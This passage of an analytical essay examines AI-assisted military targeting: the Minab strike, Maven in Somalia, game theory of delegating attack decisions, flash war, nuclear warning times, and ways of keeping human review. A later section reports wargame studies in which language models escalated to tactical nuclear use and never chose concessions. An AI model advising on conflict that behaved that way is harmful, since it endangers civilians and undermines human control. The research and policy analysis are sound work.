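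Speed did increase the number of places where an existing error in a target list could kill people. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day will hit about ten wrong places that day. At 50 strikes a day, it would hit about one every two days and have time to learn from the first mistake and recheck similar entries. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but at that day's average pace, US forces were striking about 250 more targets every six hours.

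Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, has seen the same pattern in older operations. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies what staff already do. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

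According to the UN mission, a second US strike on the same day killed 22 civilians at and around a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. The mission objected to the weapon, a new missile that scatters tungsten pellets over a wide area, which it considered too imprecise for a populated place whatever the intended target was. Centcom denied making the strike and said the missile in the footage looked Iranian, but the mission rejected this, citing weapons experts. If the mission's account is right, the mistake was in the choice of weapon, which is part of the "target" step of the kill chain, and accurate data might not have prevented it.

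### Maven's earlier record in Somalia

To learn whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous for civilians in general, researchers need to compare many strikes with and without the software, rather than study a single disaster. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looks for such evidence in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The official who ran the work there called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

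Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it. The second conclusion is stronger. The early record in Somalia does not support the claim, often made by supporters of such software, that it will spare civilians by making strikes more precise.

The increase is much harder to attribute to Maven, because the number of strikes that used it is still classified. A comparison of the years before and after December 2017 therefore mixes strikes that used the software with strikes that did not. Other things changed at about the same time. The first Trump administration loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and US forces then carried out more strikes there. Total deaths can also rise even if each strike kills fewer civilians. For example, if 10 strikes kill two civilians each and 40 later strikes kill one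 each, deaths double from 20 to 40. The 2017 software was also far cruder than the system Centcom used in 2026.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows a different danger from the one at Minab. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

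If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and someone wrongly judged it to be a threat. But without Maven the vehicle would have driven past unnoticed, and nobody would have had to make that judgement in the middle of a raid. Software that finds more objects gives people more decisions to make, and some of those decisions will be about civilians whom nobody would otherwise have seen.

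### Whether the pace brought results

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said AI tools helped American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The first day of strikes on Iran supported his claim in one sense. The strikes hit more than 1,000 targets and killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before Iran could do much to stop them.

The larger aims proved harder to reach. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) judged in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. According to O'Connor, by late November, almost nine months into the war, Khamenei's son led Iran, which was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

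In July, Cooper told his superiors in Washington that his forces had "mostly exhausted" their target list for Iran, according to Axios sources cited by O'Connor. O'Connor compares this to similar remarks by General Curtis LeMay about Korea and by Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, about Afghanistan. Air forces could run out of targets long before they had AI, but faster targeting makes this happen sooner.

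Iran kept fighting after the target list was exhausted, so either the list left out something Iran needed to keep fighting or destroying the targets on it was not enough. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In his view, the targeting systems maximize the number of strikes without addressing whether more strikes serve the larger purpose.

The exhausted target list suggests that the later part of the campaign gained little from its pace. At half the speed, US forces would have reached the same point in late November, after about nine months instead of four and a half, with the war still going on. The delay would have mattered for mobile launchers and commanders in hiding, but much less for fixed sites, and reviewers would have had twice as long for each target. The war does not prove that a slower campaign would have done better. Iran might have used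 the extra time to hide launchers or to hit back harder in the first week, and political choices unrelated to targeting may explain most of the outcome.

As the target list shrinks, the military gain from each strike also tends to fall, because planners usually attack the most valuable targets first. The chance that a target's database entry is out of date does not fall with it. If a headquarters must still strike 400 targets a day at that stage, its staff have to accept less valuable targets or find new ones in a hurry.

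## Escalation when both sides act at machine speed

The argument for removing human approval is mostly about a war against a rival that can also automate, such as China, rather than wars like those in Gaza and Iran, where a technically advanced force fought a much weaker one. The argument's last premise is that the rival will let machines decide. Whether that is a good reason to copy the rival depends on what happens when both sides let machines decide.

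### The delegation race as a game

Suppose that two countries each choose between keeping human approval for attacks and delegating it to software. If both keep approval, each scores 0. A country that delegates alone gains *g* because it acts faster, and its slower rival loses *d*. If both delegate, their gains in speed cancel out, and each loses *c*, the expected cost of automated responses feeding on each other. These are one country's payoffs:

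| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0 | −*d* |
| Delegate | *g* | −*c* |

If *g* is positive and *d* is larger than *c*, delegating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore delegate and each get −*c*, although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually mean by an AI arms race.

Even a strong fear of mutual delegation would not guarantee that leaders hold back. If *c* is larger than *d*, the game becomes what theorists call chicken, in which a country keeps human approval if it expects the rival to delegate, but delegates if it expects the rival to hold back. Each side can therefore delegate in the hope that the other is more afraid and will hold back.

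Mutual restraint is stable only if delegating alone doesn't pay, which means that *g* is zero or negative. Some invented numbers show the four possibilities:

| Game | *g* | *d* | *c* | If the rival keeps approval | If the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 8 | 6 | Delegate | Delegate |
| Chicken | 3 | 8 | 20 | Delegate | Keep approval |
| Assurance game | −2 | 8 | 6 | Keep approval | Delegate |
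| No reason to delegate | −2 | 8 | 20 | Keep approval | Keep approval |

A side that delegates alone could end up worse off if its software shoots down friendly aircraft or starts unwanted fights, and the time saved is too small to make up for this. The benefit of extra speed varies widely. In the earlier examples, removing the approver made a software repair 11 times faster but raised the chance of catching a mobile launcher by only 4 percentage points. Restraint may therefore be fairly easy to sustain for air strikes and very hard in cyber defence.

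In the assurance game with these numbers, a country does better to keep human approval if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to delegate. Two countries that both prefer restraint can still delegate because each overestimates the other's willingness to delegate.

The rival can also respond. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are monthly and the rival needs six months to notice and copy the change. Over five years, a country that delegates gains 3 a month for six months and then loses 6 a month for the remaining 54, a total of −306. But if its leaders expect a decisive war to be over in eight months, the total is 18 − 12 = +6, and delegating leaves the country better off. Restraint is therefore most likely to break down just before a war. Restraint is also hard to verify, because satellites cannot detect a change of orders or a software setting.

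### What China, Russia and the United States say and field

American writers who expect a rival to delegate often point to China. In a report for the think tank CNAS (2017), Elsa Kania wrote that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a battlefield "singularity", when human thought could no longer keep up with the tempo of combat. She noted that the PLA also thought it important for people and machines to work together. Chinese interest in faster decisions has lasted. NDU Press (2025) examined 370 *PLA Daily* articles from 2023 and found that 132 mentioned the military use of AI. Forty named decision-making as a use, while 27 named uncrewed weapons.

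Newspaper articles show what officers want, but not what they have built. For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles, published between 2020 and 2022, by officers, defence engineers and academics. Several of these writers doubted that the PLA could develop trustworthy AI or keep its communications working in an intense war. Many feared rapid, uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war, according to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*. The articles predate the current generation of AI, so the technical doubts may be out of date, but better software does not remove the worry about escalation.

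Another CSET study found that Chinese experts feared American AI would leave China less time to respond to an attack, and that they tended to overestimate what the US military's AI could do. In an assurance game, overestimating the other side can lead to delegation. Americans who take the most dramatic Chinese articles as a description of PLA policy may be making the same mistake about China.

Russia's record on keeping people in control of nuclear weapons is mixed. It is one of seven nuclear-armed states that have said, in some form, that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). But the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed its leaders. Most accounts say that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would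 pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order (Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, 2026). Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In 2018 Vladimir Putin also announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon.

Russia voted against a 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations*, 2024). A year later, the United States joined Russia in opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 (United Nations records). The US delegation objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). On 30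 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*).

All three countries want to act faster, but none has announced that it will let machines approve attacks in general. There is good evidence that rivals will delegate decisions to machines for some drones and last-ditch defences. Both sides in Ukraine are deploying AI-enabled drones and interceptors, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. The idea that rivals will also delegate decisions about whole campaigns is still mostly a guess.

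### Flash war and the 2010 crash

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or escalate before people can stop it. He draws an analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large automated order to sell futures hit a volatile market. Trading programs reacted to the falling price and to each other, and the Dow Jones index was briefly down about 9% on the day. It recovered most of the sudden drop within half an hour. Scharre also adopts the Chinese idea of a "singularity" in warfare in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

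In a military version, two fleets of drones patrol the same strait. When an opposing drone comes close, one side's software switches on its targeting radar. The other side's software treats this as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The jammed drones have orders to fire if they lose contact while an opponent is tracking them. Each rule might look sensible to the engineers who wrote it, but no one has tested the two sets together, because each side keeps its rules secret.

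A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules that set how forcefully each side responds. Suppose each response is *r* times as forceful as the one before. After *n* responses, the force has changed by a factor of *r*ⁿ. Thirty responses multiply it by about 237 if *r* is 1.2, and reduce it to almost nothing if *r* is 0.8. At one response every two seconds, either process takes a minute. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each response, it takes five hours.

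Whether the exchange escalates therefore depends on *r*, not on speed, but speed determines whether anyone has time to notice that *r* is above 1 and lower it. Slow human decisions can also lead to escalation, as they did in July 1914, and a fast system that always responded with less force than it met would de-escalate the exchange. But a commander who programs a fleet to respond that way has to accept that the enemy may exploit it.

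The comparison with the stock market understates the danger in one respect. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two opposing navies have no common authority that can pause both fleets, and the loss of a ship can't be undone.

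The market analogy is too alarming in another respect, because trades happen electronically while most weapons have to travel. A missile that needs eight minutes to arrive limits how fast an exchange can go, and drones run out of ammunition. Governments also have more reason to interrupt a war than trading firms had to rescue a market. Horowitz points out that leaders generally dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. The analogy works best in cyberspace, where attacks travel at the speed of the network. A short exchange there could still cause a slower war. For example, it could disable a computer that also carried nuclear warnings, and the computer's owner could take this as the start of a nuclear attack.

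### How fear of losing quickly can make war more likely

The prospect of war at machine speed can be dangerous even if no war breaks out. Horowitz argues that countries may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that their leaders will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear gives them a reason to adopt riskier arrangements in advance. One is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything has exploded. Another is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise lower commanders to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions.

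The same fear can encourage a first strike. Suppose a leader expects to lose *A* by striking first, mostly through retaliation, and *B* if the enemy strikes first. If the leader loses nothing by waiting when no attack comes, striking first looks better once the estimated chance of an enemy attack exceeds *A*/*B*. If *A* is 90 and *B* is 100, the leader would have to be more than 90% sure an attack was coming. If AI could track the enemy's mobile launchers and submarines well enough to prevent most retaliation, *A* might fall to 40, and any chance above 40% would be enough. The enemy can do the same calculation, which makes an attack by either side more likely.

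This is why Horowitz thinks the outcome depends mainly on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after being hit. Leaders who are confident they could retaliate can wait and have little reason to automate, while those who doubt it are more likely to take risks with automation. China's growing nuclear arsenal alarms Washington, but it could therefore reduce China's incentive to rely on automated warning or launch.

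Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the pessimistic case. To destroy an enemy's mobile launchers, a country would have to track all of them at once and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder to track, because small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat might not change much. Armed forces have barely begun to integrate modern AI with nuclear systems, so there is little evidence to settle the matter.

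### Wargames with people and with language models

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report from the research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a conventional conflict fought by people and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some changed the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

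Signalling may give a state a reason to delegate besides speed, because a side that hands the decision to a machine can claim it is no longer able to back down. Horowitz has imagined the Cuban missile crisis with autonomous American ships that would fire on any Soviet vessel crossing the blockade line. The threat would work only if Moscow believed the ships were autonomous, and it might think Washington was bluffing. A country would find it as hard to prove that it had delegated the decision as to prove that it hadn't.

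RAND's researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate. The study was exploratory, and one wargame can show that unintended escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

Since 2024, researchers have replaced the human players in wargames with large language models. Jensen and colleagues summarise two studies from that year. Rivera and colleagues had models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with national-security experts in a US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario.

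In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that the action was accidental.

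The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This resembles what Horowitz fears leaders will do when they expect to lose soon. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

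Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates of recommending nuclear use when they tested eight models in August 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. The models chose among fixed options in 76 crisis scenarios, and the country making the decision varied. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

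Part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in 28% of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still well below Payne's figures, and the rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models played to win against an opponent who kept threatening them, while Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions whose answers had no consequences.

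Inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem for a headquarters than aggressive ones. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

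None of these experiments with language models tested speed. The models took turns or answered single questions, so how long they took made no difference to the result. The experiments are evidence about what models might recommend, which matters if a tired officer accepts the recommendation, but not about how quickly two automated forces would escalate. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) came closer, with informal trials in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral towards conflict, though Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal. A War on the Rocks article argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players before drawing conclusions from such games.

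### The minutes available for a nuclear decision

A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to Amoroso and colleagues. Leaders have less time than that to decide, because their staff must first detect the launch, assess it and brief them, and crews need time to carry out any order.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the computers that processed satellite data on American missiles. A siren sounded and the word "Launch" appeared on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The system went on to report five missiles. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more, and he told his superiors the system had malfunctioned. He was right, but he later said he had been far from certain.

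Petrov's case is the standard argument for keeping a person in the loop. He rejected the warning because the attack it reported made no sense as a plan, which the software had not been built to consider. But this is one case, and a different officer on that shift might have passed the warning on. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position who had learned to trust an AI system would be less likely to suspect an error.

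Horowitz notes that AI early-warning software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders longer to think, and could reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm. Amoroso and colleagues reply that officers would have to check the software's conclusion, which could use up the time saved.

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Staff need six minutes to assess the warning and four to brief the president, and crews need five to launch. That leaves 15 minutes for the decision. If software cuts the assessment to one minute, the president has 20. But if officers then take eight minutes to make sure the software is right, the president has only 12. The software therefore helps only if officers can check its assessment quickly, for example against a separate radar, or check it while someone else briefs the president.

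Even very good software would need checking because real attacks are so rare. If a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years and a real attack happens once in a thousand years, about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about 1 in 11 is real, a great improvement but still a poor basis for launching. An alarm would be more likely to be real in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. Engineers would also have to train such software on simulated attacks, because there is hardly any data on real ones.

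The 30 minutes is a hard limit only for a leader who wants to launch missiles before the enemy destroys them. If the purpose is to retaliate, and submarines at sea will survive the attack, the leader has hours or days to decide. A country can therefore gain far more time by making its forces harder to destroy than by speeding up its warning software.

### The pledges on human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that China's official summary made the same point. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still listed both countries among the seven nuclear powers that have made such a commitment, which leaves Israel and North Korea as the two that have not.

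The 2024 statement covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. As the Jamestown Foundation observes, a country could use AI to process warning data or select targets and still keep a person in the decision. A UN resolution of December 2025 went further by demanding human control of nuclear command and communications systems as well. It passed by 118 votes to 9, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it and China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The main nuclear powers have therefore not accepted a limit on AI in the rest of the system, though a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that a country plans to automate launches.

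Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a broader limit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, which "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Bessent did not say which actions count as major, or whether setting a weapon's rules beforehand counts as involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

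On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a written declaration repeating that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. Ilaria Mazzocco of CSIS told the outlet that neither Washington nor Beijing has much incentive to restrict its own AI unless it believes the other will do the same. An unwritten agreement with no way to check compliance gives them little reason to believe the other will.

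## Ways to preserve human judgement at high tempo

A promise to keep people involved in military decisions does not tell a headquarters what to do when targets arrive faster than its staff can check them. Suppose that software proposes 200 targets in an hour and ten reviewers are on duty. They have 600 minutes between them, or three minutes per target. Twenty of the proposals are mistakes:

| Proposed targets | Number | Mistakes among them |
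|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in open desert | 60 | 2 |
| Sites that look military, such as radars | 60 | 2 |
| Buildings that a database lists as military | 40 | 8 |
| Vehicles in towns | 40 | 8 |

Suppose also that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a mistaken target misses the mistake with probability exp(−*t*/5), the same rate as in the launcher and fuel truck example. At three minutes per target, that probability is 55%, so the headquarters approves about 11 of the 20 mistaken targets. All these figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare the results of each proposal given the same 600 minutes.

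### Authority delegated in advance

A commander can permit strikes on certain targets in advance, without further approval, within limits of place, time and target type. The order might cover missile launchers and tanks in a marked area of desert, at least a kilometre from any building, from 14:00 to 18:00. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended limits of this kind for autonomous weapons, along with a limit on the scale of their use.

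The commander still judges which kinds of target are worth striking and how much risk to accept, but nobody judges each individual vehicle. This takes no time during the hour. If all 60 desert vehicles fall under the order, the reviewers have 4.3 minutes for each of the other 140 targets. Nobody catches the two mistakes in the desert, but the total number of mistakes that go ahead still falls from 11 to 9.6 because reviewers catch more of the others.

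An order like this fails when the situation changes and nobody updates the order. Suppose that civilians enter the area at random, once every 48 hours on average. The chance that nobody has entered is 92% after four hours and 61% after a day, so the order should expire quickly. A cap on strikes also helps. If strikes must stop after the first 15 until someone has looked at the results, a column of refugees that later drives into the area is in less danger. But no set of limits can replace the judgement Admiral Woodward showed off the Falklands, when he held fire on an aircraft that his rules allowed him to shoot down.

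### A supervisor above the whole cycle

Murray and colleagues write that machines now gather and process data at the start of the decision cycle and carry out orders at the end, while people do everything in between. In the second part of their essay, they propose putting a person above the whole cycle. This supervisor would set the commander's intent, the limits and the criteria for engagement, and machines would observe, interpret and execute within them at their own pace. Only the decision to use force would return to direct human control, for the sake of accountability.

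In the hypothetical hour, constant observation would spare reviewers some useless work. If 30 of the 100 vehicles drive off before anyone opens their files, and the software withdraws those targets, the ten reviewers have 3.5 minutes for each of the remaining 170. But someone has to supervise, and if two of the ten do it, the other eight have only 2.8 minutes per target, slightly less than they started with.

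The proposal keeps information current but does little to reduce the number of human decisions, which overloads this headquarters. The supervisor may also miss more errors as the watch goes on. Because machines interpret the information, the person who decides whether to use force may never see what the machines filtered out. The essay's design has not been tested.

### Decisions that staff may not hurry

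A white paper on "cognitive integration" makes commanders responsible for identifying which decisions staff may hurry. The most useful criteria seem to be how soon the information will expire and how much harm a mistake would do.

The 100 fixed sites in the example will still be there tomorrow. If the commander postpones their review, each of the 100 vehicles gets six minutes, and reviewers miss three of the ten mistakes among them instead of between five and six. The fixed sites then take a second hour to review. If another 200 proposals arrive in that hour, the backlog grows by 100 an hour, and the commander must find more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

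Sorting can go wrong in a busy headquarters because everyone thinks their own target is urgent. It also relies on descriptions that may be mistaken. If software mislabels a truck full of farm workers as a missile launcher, the truck will go to the front of the queue.

The hardest decisions are both urgent and grave, such as whether to strike a launcher parked beside a clinic. There is no extra time for these, so the commander has to decide beforehand what happens when time runs out. If the standing order is to hold fire unless a reviewer is satisfied, some launchers will escape. If the order is to strike unless a reviewer objects, an overworked reviewer who falls behind will in effect approve strikes they have not reviewed.

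### When a track record is enough

Pfaff suggests dividing up the time differently, according to whether anyone can check the software's conclusions. People can check a label on an image, and many such checks add up to a track record. Pfaff accepts this as grounds for trust, together with technical testing, good performance in varied conditions and expert opinion. People cannot check plans and forecasts, and past success is a poor guide when the situation is new.

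For these conclusions he would ask how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits its surroundings. He divides fit into three parts:

- Representational fit concerns the picture people get. It should be accurate, current and detailed enough to use, and it should show how uncertain it is.
- Inferential fit concerns explanations. They should account for the evidence, agree with what staff already know and help a commander decide whether to act.
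- Adaptive fit concerns learning. Decisions should improve as the results of earlier ones come in.

One of his tests is practical enough for a reviewer to use. Staff list the competing explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each accounts for the evidence. Suppose 40 people enter a building every morning. This fits a barracks, but it fits a school or an office equally well, so it should not raise confidence that the building is a barracks. Play markings on the ground would fit a school much better than a barracks or an office.

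In the example, 120 proposals (the desert vehicles and the sites that look military) rest mostly on what is visible in an image. The other 80 depend on inferences about who is in a building or a vehicle. Reviewers could spend one minute on each of the first group and six on each of the second, for the same total of 600 minutes. They would then approve about 8 mistakes instead of 11, without extra staff or delay.

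Other parts of the framework are harder to use. Pfaff concedes that nobody can fully judge the quality of a decision until after the action, and that a commander's threshold for acting is subjective. He gives no trial results for his measures. No one could score them all in three minutes, so that work has to be done by designers and by staff between operations.

One of the measures would mislead a headquarters that applied it too widely. To assess how well software spots anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the software finds):

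F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the area contains 240 real targets. One program proposes 200 targets, of which 180 are real, so its precision is 90% and its recall 75%. Another proposes 288, of which 216 are real, so its precision is 75% and its recall 90%. Both programs have an F1 score of 0.82, although the first proposes 20 mistaken strikes and the second 72. The score counts a missed target and a mistaken one as equally bad, which may be acceptable for anomalies that an analyst will look into but is not for strikes.

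Pfaff also warns that people can undermine an arrangement that works well at first. He cites the Natufians, prehistoric hunters who learned that a gazelle herd needs only a few males and so killed only males, preferring the largest. Over generations, the gazelles became too small to be much use as food. Reviewers who spend one minute on each radar, because the software is nearly always right about radars, may likewise lose the skill of recognising a decoy.

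### Minimum review times and independent checks

A headquarters could lock the approval button until a set time has passed. With a three-minute minimum, the ten reviewers would need the entire hypothetical hour to review all 200 targets. With a five-minute minimum, they would review only 120, and the other 80 would wait or lapse. If those 120 are typical of the full set, they include 12 mistakes, and the reviewers would miss about four.

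Locking the approval button for a fixed period, such as five minutes, guarantees reviewers time to judge a target, but they may not use it to do so. A fixed period also sets the same minimum review time for a radar as for an apartment block, although the best length of review depends on how long the target will stay in place and how much harm a mistake would do.

Commanders can plant proposals they know to be wrong to test whether reviewers are using the time. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Ten planted targets an hour would take 30 of the 600 minutes. If reviewers reject only one or two of the ten, their approval is close to a formality, however much time they spend. Engineers would have to ensure that nobody could strike a planted target.

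The benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on what that person looks at. Suppose the eight mistaken buildings have all changed use since someone last updated the database. The assumption about review times is then too generous, because a person who reads the same entry for an hour will learn nothing new. At three minutes per target, all eight get through, along with about seven of the other 12 mistakes. Adding more readers of the same entry would not catch any of the eight, and several reviews of the Minab school failed in this way.

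An independent check needs different evidence, such as a recent image, business listings or someone who knows the town. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams provided such checks before the 2025 cuts. At 15 minutes each, checks on the 40 buildings would take all 600 minutes, so they are practical only if decisions about the buildings can wait.

### Software that looks for reasons to reject a target

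After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. According to the Los Angeles Times, a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. That is the only public evidence of how well the function works, and it includes no numbers.

Such a program takes seconds to run, but people need time to check what it flags. Suppose it flags 40 of the 200 targets, including 15 of the 20 mistakes. Reviewers could spend nine minutes on each flagged target and a minute and a half on each of the others. If the evidence they need is available, they would miss about six mistakes, compared with 11 if they spent three minutes on every target.

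Moving even more time to the flagged targets would help only a little. The fewest mistakes get through, about 5.6 in total, when each flagged target gets about 13 minutes and each of the rest gets half a minute. Most of those are mistakes the program did not flag.

The main danger is that reviewers will take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound. Some Centcom staff made that mistake before the Minab strike, when Maven had no flagging function, and the mistake will be more tempting now that Maven has one. A flagging program that relies on the same database as the targeting software may also repeat the same errors. An enemy who learns what triggers a flag could paint a football pitch beside a missile store to get it flagged.

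A program that can only delay a strike is still safer than one that can approve it. A false alarm delays the strike, which matters if the target is a launcher that may move but hardly at all if it is a bridge.

### Training

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) discuss how officers will learn to review software's recommendations well. They draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's concept of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Officers develop this ability by making their own judgements, so a generation that mostly accepts software's recommendations may never acquire it. This fits Klein and colleagues' study of fire officers, who could decide in under a minute but had an average of 23 years' experience.

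The evidence cited for this worry is research in which people accepted between 60% and 80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. But the West Point cadets had only an estimated 8% chance of switching to an algorithm's wrong answer in the easier rounds, so the 60% to 80% range does not reliably predict how officers would behave.

Their remedies are mainly for military academies. Officers would write out the reasoning behind their decisions in "narrative audits", practise challenging the machine and each other, and keep command records that note possible bias. Officers would also keep a way of working without the software.

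Few of these exercises fit into the hypothetical hour. Spending two minutes writing down the reasons for each decision would take 400 of the reviewers' 600 minutes. Explaining only one decision in 20 would take 20 minutes, although a tired officer can always decide first and come up with the reasons afterwards. Making one of the ten reviewers a full-time challenger would cut the others' time per target from 3 minutes to 2.7.

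More immediately, practice without the software shows how many targets a staff can handle by hand. If ten people each take 20 minutes per target, they can handle 30 an hour. A commander who knows that limit before the network fails can choose which 30 targets matter most.

### Combining the measures

The ten reviewers can combine methods. Suppose the commander delegates strikes on the desert vehicles and has the reviewers start with the town vehicles, spending eight minutes on each. That takes 320 minutes of reviewer time. They then spend 15 minutes checking each building against fresh evidence and one minute on each site that looks military, which takes another 660 minutes. Working in parallel, the ten reviewers finish in 98 minutes.

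If the fresh evidence is as informative as the formula assumes, they approve about 5.7 mistakes. If they had spread the same 98 minutes evenly and read only the database entries for the buildings, they would have approved about 12.5, because all eight outdated entries would have passed. Most of the improvement comes from using different evidence for the buildings, which are the targets for which delay matters least.

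If 200 new proposals arrive every hour, this plan needs 17 reviewers instead of 10. A commander who cannot find seven more reviewers has to strike fewer targets or accept more mistakes.

### Whether a pause helps the enemy

The usual objection to compulsory review is that an enemy without it will act first. A version of this argument appears in the unpublished US targeting doctrine of April 2026. Bloomberg News reports that, according to the doctrine, US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI.

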